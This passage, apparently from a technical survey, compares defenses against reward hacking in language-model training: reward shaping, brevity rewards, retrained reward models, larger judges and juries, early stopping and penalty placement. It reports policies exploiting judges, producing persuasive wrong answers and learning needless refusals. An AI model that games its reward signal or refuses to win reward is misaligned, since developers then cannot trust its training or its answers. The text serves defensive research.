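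These experiments used math and programming tasks whose results a program could check, but preference-based rewards can cause similar problems. Suppose a refusal has a 0.05 chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and a 0.99 chance on harmlessness. PAR uses these probabilities as rewards, so the refusal totals 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 for an answer that ties on both. Adding log-sigmoid rewards instead gives −3.01 for the refusal and −1.39 for the other answer, so that method avoids scoring the refusal higher here.

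A developer could also reward brevity only when the judge prefers an answer to the reference answer. Short answers that the judge recognizes as bad would then get no brevity reward, but a persuasive wrong answer could still get both the preference reward and the brevity reward.

### Combining defenses

A policy can still exploit a reward model that has been retrained to resist known exploits. Baldo and colleagues used the habits they had discovered to create about 15,000 new training pairs and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, almost the same as before, and a new policy still hacked it, mostly through different habits. They retrained the model only once, before the new run, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers updated it throughout training.

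Larger judges can still be exploited. Liu and colleagues tested judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning first. With larger judges, hacking generally began later and the policies reached higher peaks, but every run eventually failed, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this. Using several judges can remove errors that only one of them makes, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a jury keeps any flaw its members share. In its experiments, the policy learned to refuse because the judges all doubted some of the same answers.

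Early stopping is a stronger alternative when developers have a reliable test. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, stopping the raw-score run at its best checkpoint would have provided about three-quarters of the advantage that penalties had at step 200. That estimate is slightly too high, since the best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is. Finding that checkpoint is the bigger problem. Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers, but a developer training a model to summarize long documents or give advice often doesn't have them.

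Shaping could make the other defenses more effective by giving developers more time to use them. PAR delayed the collapse in most of Fu and colleagues' runs, and such a delay would give developers more time to find a new habit, refresh a judge or stop training. Automatic warnings such as GPRL's drift monitor could help them decide when to check for one. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Baldo and colleagues tested shaping with these defenses. The PAR experiments had only a fixed length penalty, and Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize used unshaped scores.

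A penalty would have less effect on high-scoring answers if it were subtracted before PAR's sigmoid rather than after. If an answer scores 4 points above the reference answer, subtracting a penalty of 0.5 before the sigmoid lowers PAR's reward by only 0.01. Once its scores were high, the policy could keep producing the penalized behavior and lose almost no reward. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would keep its full effect, but 0.5 would then be half of PAR's range, so a developer would probably want a smaller value.
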